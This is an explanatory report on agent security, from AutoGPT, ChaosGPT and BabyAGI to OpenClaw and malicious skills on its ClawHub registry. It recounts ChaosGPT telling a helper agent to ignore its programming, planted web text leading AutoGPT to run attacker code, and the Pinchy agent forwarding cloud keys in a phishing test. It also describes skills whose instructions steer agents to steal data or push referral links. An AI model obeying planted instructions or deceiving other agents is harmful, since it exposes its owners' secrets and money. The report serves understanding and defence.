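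ChaosGPT also started a second agent to research weapons. Futurism reports that this agent replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming, but it still refused, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the whole effort had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

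Vice's reporter found this funny, but a member of AutoGPT's chat server wrote, "This is not funny." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm, but treated it as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which anyone can use a dangerous technology and so the most reckless person decides what happens, even if everyone else is sensible.

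Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 50,000 would give an agent such a goal. Among 100,000 users, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. The Center for AI Safety was therefore right that developers should expect somebody to try. ChaosGPT is weaker evidence that somebody will try in earnest, since its owner may have been joking and might have stopped the agent if it had made progress. But developers can't count on that, and an agent given such a goal as a joke could do as much damage as one given it in earnest.

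Two things limited ChaosGPT, neither of them a safety measure in AutoGPT itself. The agent planned badly and could do little more than search and tweet, and OpenAI had trained its models to refuse some harmful requests. That training only partly worked. According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the same model as the helper, so one copy of the model played the villain as instructed while another refused to assist. OpenAI could also have ended the run at any time by blocking the owner's account.

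That second limit has since become much easier to avoid. In 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that such agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4, and they now can. Someone running an agent on a private copy of Hermes 4 would meet fewer refusals, and no company could block them.

AutoGPT's approval step could not have helped either, even if the owner had left it on. It protects users from agent actions they don't want. If the user wants to cause harm, approval only gives them more control over how the agent does it.

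### BabyAGI and the paperclips

Nakajima gave BabyAGI the less openly harmful goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The goal comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make paperclips. BabyAGI's output stated that the goal was rather dangerous and that its first task should be to create safety protocols. Yudkowsky, who had criticised Mindpixel's voting system more than 20 years earlier, shared the result approvingly.

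In Nakajima's account, BabyAGI only put safety first on its list, though Latent Space called this a refusal to turn the world into paperclips. It is unclear whether BabyAGI would have followed its own protocols later. The thought experiment was probably in the model's training data, so the model may have recognised the example without being cautious in general. Nakajima's original version could only write text, so it could not have made paperclips. The result is mildly encouraging about OpenAI's model, but it is almost no evidence about BabyAGI's design, which had no safety check of its own to produce the response.

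### Planted text

An agent that reads web pages can also do harm without a malicious user or goal. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) reported that text planted on a website could lead AutoGPT to run an attacker's code. It also reported that the maintainers made straightforward fixes on 28 June, two weeks after learning of the flaws.

Two weeks was a good response for a project still run mostly by volunteers. The underlying weakness, prompt injection, remained because a language model receives its user's instructions and the pages it reads as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Richards and colleagues discussed prompt injection in their talk later that year but offered no solution. Silen Naihin of the AutoGPT team also argued that agents would eventually need root access, or complete control of a computer, to do everything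 a person can do with it. That access would also make planted text more dangerous.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2026

Nakajima never turned BabyAGI into a company, and he archived the original in September 2024. Its replacement is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself. Nakajima says he has "never held a job as a developer" and warns people not to use the framework for real products, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*. He last changed the code in January 2026, according to What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI*.

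AutoGPT is still very active. Richards is now its chief executive, and the company's main product is a platform where people build agents by connecting ready-made blocks. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* quotes the project as calling these "continuous AI agents", although AutoGPT's user guide still warned against using continuous mode in 2024. An agent that follows a sequence set by its owner is more predictable than one that can choose any command at any time, so the move to promoting continuous agents is less reckless than it sounds.

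The platform is also less open than the original program. According to SourcePulse's *AutoGPT by Significant-Gravitas*, most of the code has the permissive MIT licence, but the platform's code has the Polyform Shield licence, which forbids using it in competing products. This restriction means the platform is not open source by the usual definition.

Later frameworks kept the basic loop. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* credits BabyAGI's simple code with influencing CrewAI and LangGraph, two popular tools for building agents. Add-ons from outsiders also became common, such as Hermes Agent's skills. Small teams often had more code to review than they could read, and AutoGPT's maintainers now also have to deal with contributions written by other people's agents.

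In May 2026, AutoGPT had about 150 proposed changes waiting for review, many of them from agents. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle and his colleagues handle them. Contributors must fill in a template that includes a test plan, and its wording prompts agents to run the program and try the change themselves. New code for the platform's internal systems must come with tests that cover at least 80% of it. Contributors must also sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which agents still find difficult, so a person is usually involved in each proposal.

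Tindle's team now rarely receives code that doesn't work. It accepted 1,412 changes in the 61 days from late September to late November 2026, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. That is about 23 a day, nearly twice the rate at which proposals arrived during the 2023 rush. The automatic checks are much better at catching careless contributors than malicious ones, because a hidden back door can come with a completed template and excellent tests. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) explains that the maintainers of OpenClaw, whose agents run continuously on users' own machines, have also had to rethink which contributors to trust.

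## OpenClaw: securing an agent that runs on its users' own machines

OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps. According to GitHub, no project on the site has grown faster. The assistant works in the same basic loop as AutoGPT, but language models have improved greatly since 2023, and OpenClaw runs their commands without asking for approval by default.

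Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna and released it in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the project's earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw became famous around the end of January 2026, when people began discussing it on the technology site Hacker News.

### What the agent can reach

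A program called the Gateway runs in the background and connects the owner's chat apps to a language model. Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking what last month's invoices add up to:

1. The Gateway checks whether this sender may use the agent.
2. It passes the message to the model, along with a list of tools the model can use.
3. The model asks for a tool, such as a command that searches the Documents folder for invoices.
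4. The Gateway runs the command and gives the model the result.
5. The model asks for another tool or writes an answer, which the Gateway sends back over WhatsApp.

The agent's commands run on the owner's computer, even if the model runs in a remote data centre. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, use the network and, if the owner has connected a chat app, send messages to anyone. It can also run commands on other devices that the owner has paired with the Gateway.

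The agent can act without waiting for a request. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that watches a mailbox for security notices and messages its owner when one mentions a product they run. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that agents like this blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said the basic tension in such systems is that the same access makes them both interesting and dangerous.

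### One trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's trust model mostly governs who may share an agent. One Gateway should serve one person, or a team whose members all trust one another. People who might attack one another need separate Gateways, ideally under separate accounts on the computer. OpenClaw's documentation in May mentioned only a single trusted operator, but by September the developers had added teams whose members trust one another.

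Under this rule, everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. If Alice connects her agent to a Slack channel that Bob also uses, Bob can ask the agent to open Alice's files, and the maintainers would not count this as a security flaw. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same Gateway, including other people's.

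The trust model also explains why OpenClaw dropped AutoGPT's approval step. If only the computer's owner gives orders, there seems little reason to ask permission for each one. The developers say this default is intentional.

OpenClaw's maintainers trust the owner but not the language model. In the documentation, they tell owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage it could do. Before version 2026.4.23, according to the OSV vulnerability database, a flaw let the agent change some of OpenClaw's protected settings. The developers had blocked changes to a list of forbidden settings, so the agent could change anything missing from the list. They fixed the flaw by allowing changes only to a short list of permitted settings. Only the owner could start such a request, but the maintainers still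 rated the flaw high severity because it let the model change settings reserved for the owner.

The maintainers close prompt injection reports that show only that planted text can make the model misbehave. A report counts only if the attack also gets past a login, a permission rule or a sandbox. This is a sensible way to manage a bug list, since no one can fix prompt injection with a patch, but users can still lose data to the attacks it excludes.

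Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis ran four phishing simulations on an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy, using models from Google and OpenAI. Pinchy had access to a Gmail inbox containing fake passwords and customer records. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Pinchy failed both tests that relied on social engineering. When an email asked for access to a test system, Pinchy forwarded cloud keys and database passwords to an outside Gmail address.

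Nobody had to break into OpenClaw to do this. The rule of one trusted person covers who gives the agent orders, but an email assistant spends much of its time reading text from strangers. Owners therefore depend heavily on the last part of the developers' advice, which is to limit the damage, and OpenClaw's default settings do little to limit it.

### Exposed installations and the first fixes

Some early users put their Gateways directly on the public internet, where anyone could try to connect. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026, SecurityWeek reported. The security company AISLE cites a count by other researchers of more than 42,000, of which 93% (about 39,000) were open to attack through their default settings. Neither figure measures break-ins, and the two may differ because of their dates or methods.

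The developers had already started to change the defaults. At first, OpenClaw accepted messages from anyone who could reach it, but in January it switched to pairing, which requires the owner to approve each new contact.

Another early complaint was about how OpenClaw stored passwords. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* objected that OpenClaw put every API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a single unencrypted file that every add-on could read. Malicious add-ons soon searched for that file. Auth0 sells software for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in its preferred solution, which is to give agents limited, delegated permissions. But it is right that encryption alone would not have helped much, because an add-on with permission to use the keys would still have got them.

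Researchers also found ordinary programming errors. One of the most serious, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal the token that controlled a Gateway and take it over. In February, the security company Endor Labs disclosed six more flaws:

- Three let an attacker make OpenClaw connect to an address of the attacker's choice, such as a private service that outsiders could not normally reach.
- Two let an attacker send OpenClaw fake notifications from the phone services Telnyx and Twilio.
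- One let somebody who had already logged in read any file on the Gateway's computer, by asking the browser tool to upload it (GitLab).

According to a news report reposted on longform.social, Endor Labs published a working attack for each of the six vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's developers released patches and advisories. *Six New Critical Vulnerabilities Patched* (2026), a page on the community site OpenClaw Hunt, overstates the danger in its title. The scores it lists range from 6.5 to 7.6 out of 10, which is medium to high on the usual scale, where "critical" begins at 9.

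AISLE itself found 15 flaws, which accounted for about a fifth of the advisories OpenClaw had published by then. At least ten were rated high severity or worse, and the developers patched all 15. AISLE was advertising the system that found them, but it was fair to ask, as AISLE did in closing, what flaws nobody had found yet.

### What the 1,309 advisories mean

*How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by Steinberger on OpenClaw's blog, gives the project's own figures on security advisories from 10 January to 30 April 2026.

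| | All advisories | Marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published as real flaws | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |
| Share published | 41% | 13% |

The maintainers had presumably not yet decided on the remaining 28. Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. He blames AI tools that write convincing but empty reports, and researchers who want to say they found a flaw in a famous program. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had stopped paying for reports because they too were getting too many empty ones.

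The 746 closed reports may not all have been false alarms. Steinberger's examples include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine). A reporter who wrote that may have described the program's behaviour accurately but disagreed with the trust model. OpenClaw has not said how many of the closed reports described behaviour it allows by design, rather than something that could not happen. Behaviour allowed by design may still matter to an owner who never read the trust model.

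The number of new reports did fall, as Steinberger says. *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, a summary of a talk he gave earlier, gives a total of 1,142 reports, or 16.6 a day, about twice the rate for the Linux kernel. If that count also began on 10 January, it ran until about 19 March, and the project received only 167 more reports in the six weeks to 30 April, about four a day. The code may have become harder to attack, the published trust model may have discouraged weak reports, or some researchers may have lost interest.

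People also quote much lower totals for OpenClaw, such as 169 advisories or 512 vulnerabilities. These don't necessarily contradict Steinberger's figures, because they can come from different lists and dates. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* follows three lists: OpenClaw's own repository advisories, GitHub's advisory database for all projects, and the public register of CVE numbers. A flaw can appear on one list but not another. For example, OpenClaw Hunt gives CVE numbers for only three of the six flaws found by Endor Labs, so the same research could count as six advisories or three CVEs.

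The date of the count makes an even bigger difference. AISLE's share implies that OpenClaw had published roughly 75 advisories when AISLE wrote, and by the end of April there were 535, so a count of 169 would have been correct at some point in between. Totals for "vulnerabilities" are even harder to compare, because one advisory can cover several flaws, two can describe the same one, and an automated scan may list hundreds of suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed.

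### From one maintainer to a foundation

At first, Steinberger made every release himself. He now shares the work with an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation, and each release must pass scripted checks and be signed off. Volunteers, most of whom have other jobs, sort reports and review code. The project's head of security is Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln. But the copy of OpenClaw's security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5* describes the project as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for reports.

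Companies filled some of the gap. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, NVIDIA lent engineers, and Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for open-source security. OpenAI provides free use of its models and a tool that looks for security flaws. Many of these companies had a direct interest in the work because businesses were by then using OpenClaw for real customers and staff.

The foundation Altman promised in February was not announced until July 2026, partly because of difficulties with American banks. Steinberger compared leading it to running a company on "hard mode", because it has all of a company's duties and many volunteers whom nobody can really direct. Vincent Koc, an early volunteer maintainer, became its chief architect, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

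A foundation makes OpenClaw less dependent on one person, but Steinberger still helps make the releases and now also runs a team inside OpenAI. He says OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent. That commitment matters most if a change would help OpenClaw's users but hurt OpenAI, such as making it easier to switch to a rival's models.

The volume of code is a more immediate problem. Rudolph (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that version 2.0, released on 30 August, combined more than 16,000 proposed changes from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. It came nearly seven weeks after the previous release. If most of the changes arrived in that time, the team accepted over 300 a day, more than ten times AutoGPT's recent rate.

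No group of volunteers could read all of that carefully. OpenClaw relies on automatic scanners to catch weak code and tests how the agent behaves after every proposed change. Like AutoGPT's checks, these are better at catching careless mistakes than hidden back doors. The developers have also moved many features from the core program into plug-ins. This leaves them less code to defend but, as with AutoGPT's plug-ins, makes users depend more on code the core team may not have reviewed.

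### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, a security company. OpenAI had arranged it through Patch the Planet, a programme in which researchers use AI to search important open-source software for flaws. According to OpenAI, security engineers check the findings before a project's maintainers see them, and then help write the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the programme's first week.

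The audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 flaws: 2 high-severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports that the developers fixed everything that needed action, both in version 2.0 and in a long-term support version for people who update less often. The 24 flaws came from 27 private advisories, a much higher yield than earlier in the year, when 535 were published from 1,309 reports. This suggests that a few people who check their findings help maintainers more than a large crowd who don't.

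Most of the recurring errors concerned permissions:

- **Lost limits.** Permissions did not always carry over when one request set off several steps. For example, a colleague with limited access might ask an agent for something, and a helper agent might then do it with full access.
- **Several names for one thing.** OpenClaw sometimes had more than one internal name for the same user or object, so a rule that blocked one name could miss another.
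- **Checking one thing and doing another.** The program might approve access to one file and then open a different one, because something had changed between the check and the action.
- **Permissions that outlived their removal.** If an administrator removed someone's access while that person's task was running, the task could carry on with the old permissions.

The last kind of error is typical of agents. An ordinary website can check a user's permission at each click, but an agent may work for hours on one request, so it has to keep checking that permission as it works.

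These flaws matter more as OpenClaw becomes a tool for teams, since someone who uses it alone has no one else's access to limit. Version 2.0 introduced shared sessions, in which the owner can let other people read, suggest changes or take part. According to Pogorelec, OpenClaw's developers warn that these controls are not a security boundary.

The audit is the best outside evidence of OpenClaw's security, though the organisation that arranged it also employs the project's founder. OpenClaw also changes very fast. Rudolph estimates that version 2.0 contained about half of all the changes ever accepted into the program. Five days after the audit's results came out, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in OpenClaw's Slack connection. It is unclear whether Trail of Bits had also found it.

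### Did openness make OpenClaw safer?

Steinberger thinks OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open. "Open is how we get to safe at all," he wrote. There is good evidence that it became safer. Its developers closed the most obvious holes within weeks, and in the summer experts found no critical flaws. Version 2.0 also refuses to complete a network installation that would leave the Gateway open without a password, which was the problem in January.

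The evidence that openness was the cause is weaker. Anyone could study the code and suggest repairs, but Hermes Agent is open too, and according to public records, Nous Research didn't reply to early warnings about several of its flaws. OpenClaw was also famous enough, unlike most open projects, to attract both a crowd of researchers and engineers from some of the world's richest companies. A famous closed program might have attracted similar help. This way of improving also put users at risk, because thousands of them ran the program while outsiders were still finding its worst flaws.

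Public scrutiny is also better at finding mistakes than at changing the developers' deliberate decisions. The main criticisms of version 2.0 concern two such decisions. It still runs the agent outside a sandbox by default, and it stores secrets such as API keys unencrypted.

OpenClaw had offered a sandbox since at least May, when OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* listed it as off by default. With the sandbox on, the agent's commands run in a closed container, usually without access to the internet or the owner's files. The Gateway itself stays outside, and owners can allow particular tools to bypass the container. An agent confined this way is much safer, but it can't tidy the owner's Documents folder or install a program, which may be why the owner wanted it. Steinberger says some earlier security measures already took features away from ordinary users to stop attacks most of them would never face.

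An intermediate setting runs group chats in the sandbox and the owner's own chat outside it. This would be a better default because it would protect an owner who adds the agent to a busy channel without thinking about who else is there. It would not have helped with a test like Pinchy's if the agent read its email in the owner's main session.

The case against unencrypted secrets is less clear-cut. According to OpenClaw's September documentation, the secrets are stored in a database file that only the account running OpenClaw can open. Encrypting the file would protect them if a backup or laptop were stolen. It would give less protection against malicious software on a running machine, because an agent that starts without its owner has to keep the decryption key somewhere nearby. The developers recommend an outside password manager such as 1Password for people who need stronger protection.

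The two defaults are riskier in combination. TechSpot reports that version 2.0 has a masked form for entering passwords, which keeps them out of the chat and away from the model. But an agent outside the sandbox normally runs under an account that can open the database. If the agent followed a planted instruction to read the database and send its contents to a stranger, the file permissions would presumably not stop it.

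OpenClaw has built a cleverer protection for secrets, described in *Shared secret store and egress proxy*. A small program gives the agent a meaningless code in place of the real key. When the agent sends a request to a service such as OpenAI, the program swaps the code for the key just before the request leaves the computer. It makes the swap only for websites the owner has listed, so a thief who obtained the code could not use it anywhere else. The agent can therefore use a key without having access to it, which deals with the problem Auth0 described. In October, this protection was still off by default.

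The sandbox also seems to have stayed off by default. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a test of version 2026.9.3 in which Parvez Mohammed found that an agent on a Mac mini could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. Under OpenClaw's trust model, this is normal behaviour for an agent without a sandbox, though ClawBeat calls it a critical vulnerability. The summary of the newest release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, lists full backups, new ways to find skills and other features, but does not mention the sandbox default or encryption. The developers do not appear to have announced a change to either.

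CertiK, another security company, advises people without technical skills to wait for a hardened version before giving an agent like this access to their accounts. OpenClaw already includes much of this hardening, but those users are the least likely to find the settings and turn them on. Mohammed did get a warning from OpenClaw's built-in security check, which rated his setup critical because the agent had web access and no sandbox.

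## ClawHub: checking add-ons that anyone can publish

OpenClaw's maintainers can patch flaws in their own program, but its agents also follow skills written by strangers. Many of these come from ClawHub, the project's public registry. ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 and nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). The security company Snyk found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

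In January, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Nobody had to review it before other people could install it.

### Why skills are hard to vet

A skill is a folder containing SKILL.md, a file of instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts and reference material. When a task seems to match a skill's description, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, using whatever access its owner has given it. Only about one in ten skills on ClawHub includes separate code files, so a reviewer usually has to judge what a capable agent would do after reading the instructions.

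A skill called money-radar shows how such text can do harm. It offered advice on foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links on that list. The user therefore got advertising that looked like expert advice, and the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. Antivirus software has little to detect in such a skill, because "use the link provided" is an ordinary instruction.

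Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and several dozen products now use it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of its risks come from the design itself. An agent can be built to distrust any instructions it finds on a web page, which should contain only information, but it is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. The user also approves a skill only once, after which it may read files, download code and open network connections without asking again. The format doesn't require a binding list of what a skill needs, so software has no declared limits to enforce if a weather skill reads the user's passwords.

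ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, were safer in these respects. They ran on their makers' servers, could perform only declared operations, and had to go through a review. But they were harder to write, could do much less, and had few users.

### ClawHavoc

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. Seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. The next day another security company, Koi (2026), exposed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to audit every skill on the site, and then checked each of its findings.

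A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a way to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, and had professional-looking documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section contained instructions to install a helper program, which was malware. Windows users got a password-protected ZIP file, which many antivirus scanners cannot open, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal.

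On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys programmers use to log in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

A few malicious skills outside the main campaign worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent its author the file where OpenClaw kept its API keys. Two others, for users of the betting site Polymarket, had hundreds of lines of working code and a single line that gave an attacker control of the computer whenever somebody ran a search.

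Antiy traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which published 1,067 of them, or 90%. One of the two, hightower6eu, published 677. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, described this user as a malware publisher "in plain sight". Even a daily limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably.

It is unclear how many people lost anything. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from a third account still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. In most cases, downloading a skill was not enough to cause a loss, because the user also had to follow the fake instructions.

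The count of 1,184 malicious skills is older than the count of 824, though people often quote the counts as if they rose from 341 to 824 to 1,184.

| Source | Counted up to | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | About 1 February | 341 | The 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Every package in ClawHub's history, including deleted ones |
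| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | Continued scans as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 skills |

Koi could probably find only what was still on the site when it looked, whereas Antiy went through the site's history. Antiy also counted packages, so it may have counted some skills more than once.

Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. It used a different method, based on a standard list of risks for language models, but timing may explain much of the difference from Koi's result. Without the skills flagged as malicious, Koi's sample has 2,516 left and *ClawdPwned*'s has 2,507, so *ClawdPwned* may have covered nearly the same registry just before the mass upload or just after moderators began cleaning it up.

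### The checks ClawHub added

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills. If three different users reported a skill, the site hid it automatically. This was quick to build, but anyone with three accounts could presumably have used it to hide a competitor's skill. Antiy called it necessary but far from sufficient.

Later in February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, where a language model summarised what the skill did. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language would not match any known virus.

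By the end of May the process had more stages, which Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe:

1. The publisher uploads a skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. A static scanner searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus programs. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model, looks at what the instructions would let an agent do.
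3. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, gives these results to another language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, along with information about the skill's origin and history. The model judges the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. ClawHub publishes the verdict with a "Skill Card" that describes the skill.

ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill does what it claims to do. For example, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) covers a skill that offered to check OpenClaw's security. Its instructions directed the agent to download and run programs from GitHub, which its description did not mention. ClawScan rated it suspicious, with medium confidence. That seems right because, even if the skill was legitimate, an owner would want to know about the download beforehand.

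Both moderators and automatic rules can act against publishers. According to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, the static scanner could once hide all of a publisher's skills if one of them matched a known malicious pattern, but according to later documentation it no longer can. ClawHub now checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, automatically warns the worst, and may automatically ban them if they have not improved by a deadline (OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*). A publisher who objects to a verdict can request a rescan, or download the results, fix the skill and upload a new version. Banned publishers can appeal through a form.

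Anyone can also download ClawScan, which can run several outside scanners, according to its listing on pkg.go.dev. Honest publishers can use it to find problems before they upload a skill, but it also lets attackers keep editing a malicious skill until the scanners no longer flag it.

### What the scanners found in 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected the results for 67,453 skills on 31 May. The table shows the share of each group's skills that each scanner flagged.

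| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, just over half of all skills. All three flagged only 468 (0.69% of all skills), and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

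The last figure is less surprising given that SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the other two scanners flagged about 5,000 each. Even if SkillSpector had caught everything the others caught, at least 70% of the flagged skills would still have had only one flag. The comparison between VirusTotal and the static scanner is better evidence of disagreement. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected if each had flagged its skills at random.

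A registry therefore can't rely on counting flags. If ClawHub blocked every skill with at least one flag, it would block 15,273 that ClawScan rated clean and still miss 50 of the 206 malicious ones. If it blocked only skills that all three scanners flagged, it would stop at most 14 of the 206, because SkillSpector flagged only 14.

ClawHub's newest documentation, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis and a Tencent scanner called A.I.G, but no longer lists VirusTotal. ClawHub may still run VirusTotal in the background, but if not, it has dropped the scanner that flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them.

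### Why the scanners disagree

Imagine three versions of a skill that summarises a user's email. All three have the same polite, well-written description.

The first version includes a helper program that is really a known password stealer. VirusTotal recognises the file because antivirus companies have seen it before. SkillSpector may find nothing, because it mainly analyses the instructions and declared abilities, which look fine.

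The second version contains a script that is not malicious but carelessly passes each email's subject line to the command line. Someone could take over the computer by sending an email with a command as its subject. The static scanner may flag this pattern, but VirusTotal probably won't, because the script is not known malware.

The third version contains no code. One sentence in its instructions tells the agent to forward every message that mentions an invoice to an outside address, "for backup". VirusTotal has no suspicious file to detect, and the static scanner may not have a pattern for that sentence. SkillSpector is the most likely to detect that a tool for summarising email has no need to forward it.

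So three scanners can disagree about a skill even when each is working as intended. SkillSpector's score also reflects how much a skill can do more than whether it is malicious. It gave its maximum score, 100, to a skill that uses the user's own login to copy meeting notes to their computer. ClawScan judged that skill clean because the skill's description disclosed what it did.

### Why the labels are not the truth

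A language model labeled the 206 skills malicious. Koc and colleagues say that a different model might separate clean from suspicious skills differently, and they warn against using their data to estimate how common malicious skills are. They also note that agreement between SkillSpector and ClawScan is not independent confirmation, because SkillSpector relies partly on a language model and ClawScan's model receives SkillSpector's results before classifying a skill.

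The labels also cover more than theft. ClawScan labeled one skill malicious because it promoted ways to get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots, which could harm the websites but not necessarily the person who installed the skill. A remote control for Roku TVs, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was labeled suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram and did not explain this clearly. "Suspicious" means that users should read the findings before installing, and most skills with this label are probably not attacks.

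Some of the clean labels are probably wrong too. In mid-May, ClawHub's automatic audit passed a skill for Mac users that installed a password stealer. Koc and colleagues say people have confirmed that some of the skills in their data are malicious, but they have not released those labels. They suggest a later version could include human judgments on the skills the scanners disagree about most. Until then, the study is better evidence of how the scanners differ than of which is right.

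### The cost of false alarms

In roughly April 2026, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious, according to OpenClaw. Handling such appeals leaves a small team less time to look for malicious publishers.

False alarms are hard to avoid when most skills are harmless. In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 malicious skills and 990 harmless ones, so only one warning in 12 will be correct.

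False alarms are also a problem for users. ClawScan labeled 37.8% of the skills in the study suspicious. Anyone who installs a few skills will soon see such a warning on one that works well, and may take the next warning less seriously. ClawHub has since tried to make its warnings more precise. Its pages now show a risk level, which describes how much power a skill has, and a separate audit status, which advises the user what to do. A skill that posts to social media might get "medium" risk and the status "Review", neither of which implies that its author is dishonest.

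### Harmful skills in mid-2026

The checks clearly made ClawHub harder to abuse, but some malicious skills got past them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in June that it had found five on ClawHub between February and May that were still available:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for traders, and installed a password stealer on Macs. They used the same false "prerequisite" as ClawHavoc had.
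- One hid a malicious command in an oversized file, which scanners often skip. Another security company had exposed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- One was money-radar.
- One told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's digital wallet. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents got any and sell it to outsiders, who might mistake the agents' activity for real demand.

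ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 did not claim that these were the only malicious ones among ClawHub's tens of thousands of skills. The last two also show why better antivirus software would not be enough, since an agent could do the damage by following instructions. In the same month, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported another problem, in which a publisher takes a name that appears to belong to somebody else. ClawHub now has a separate process for disputes over names. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that outside testers have also got skills past marketplace scanners.

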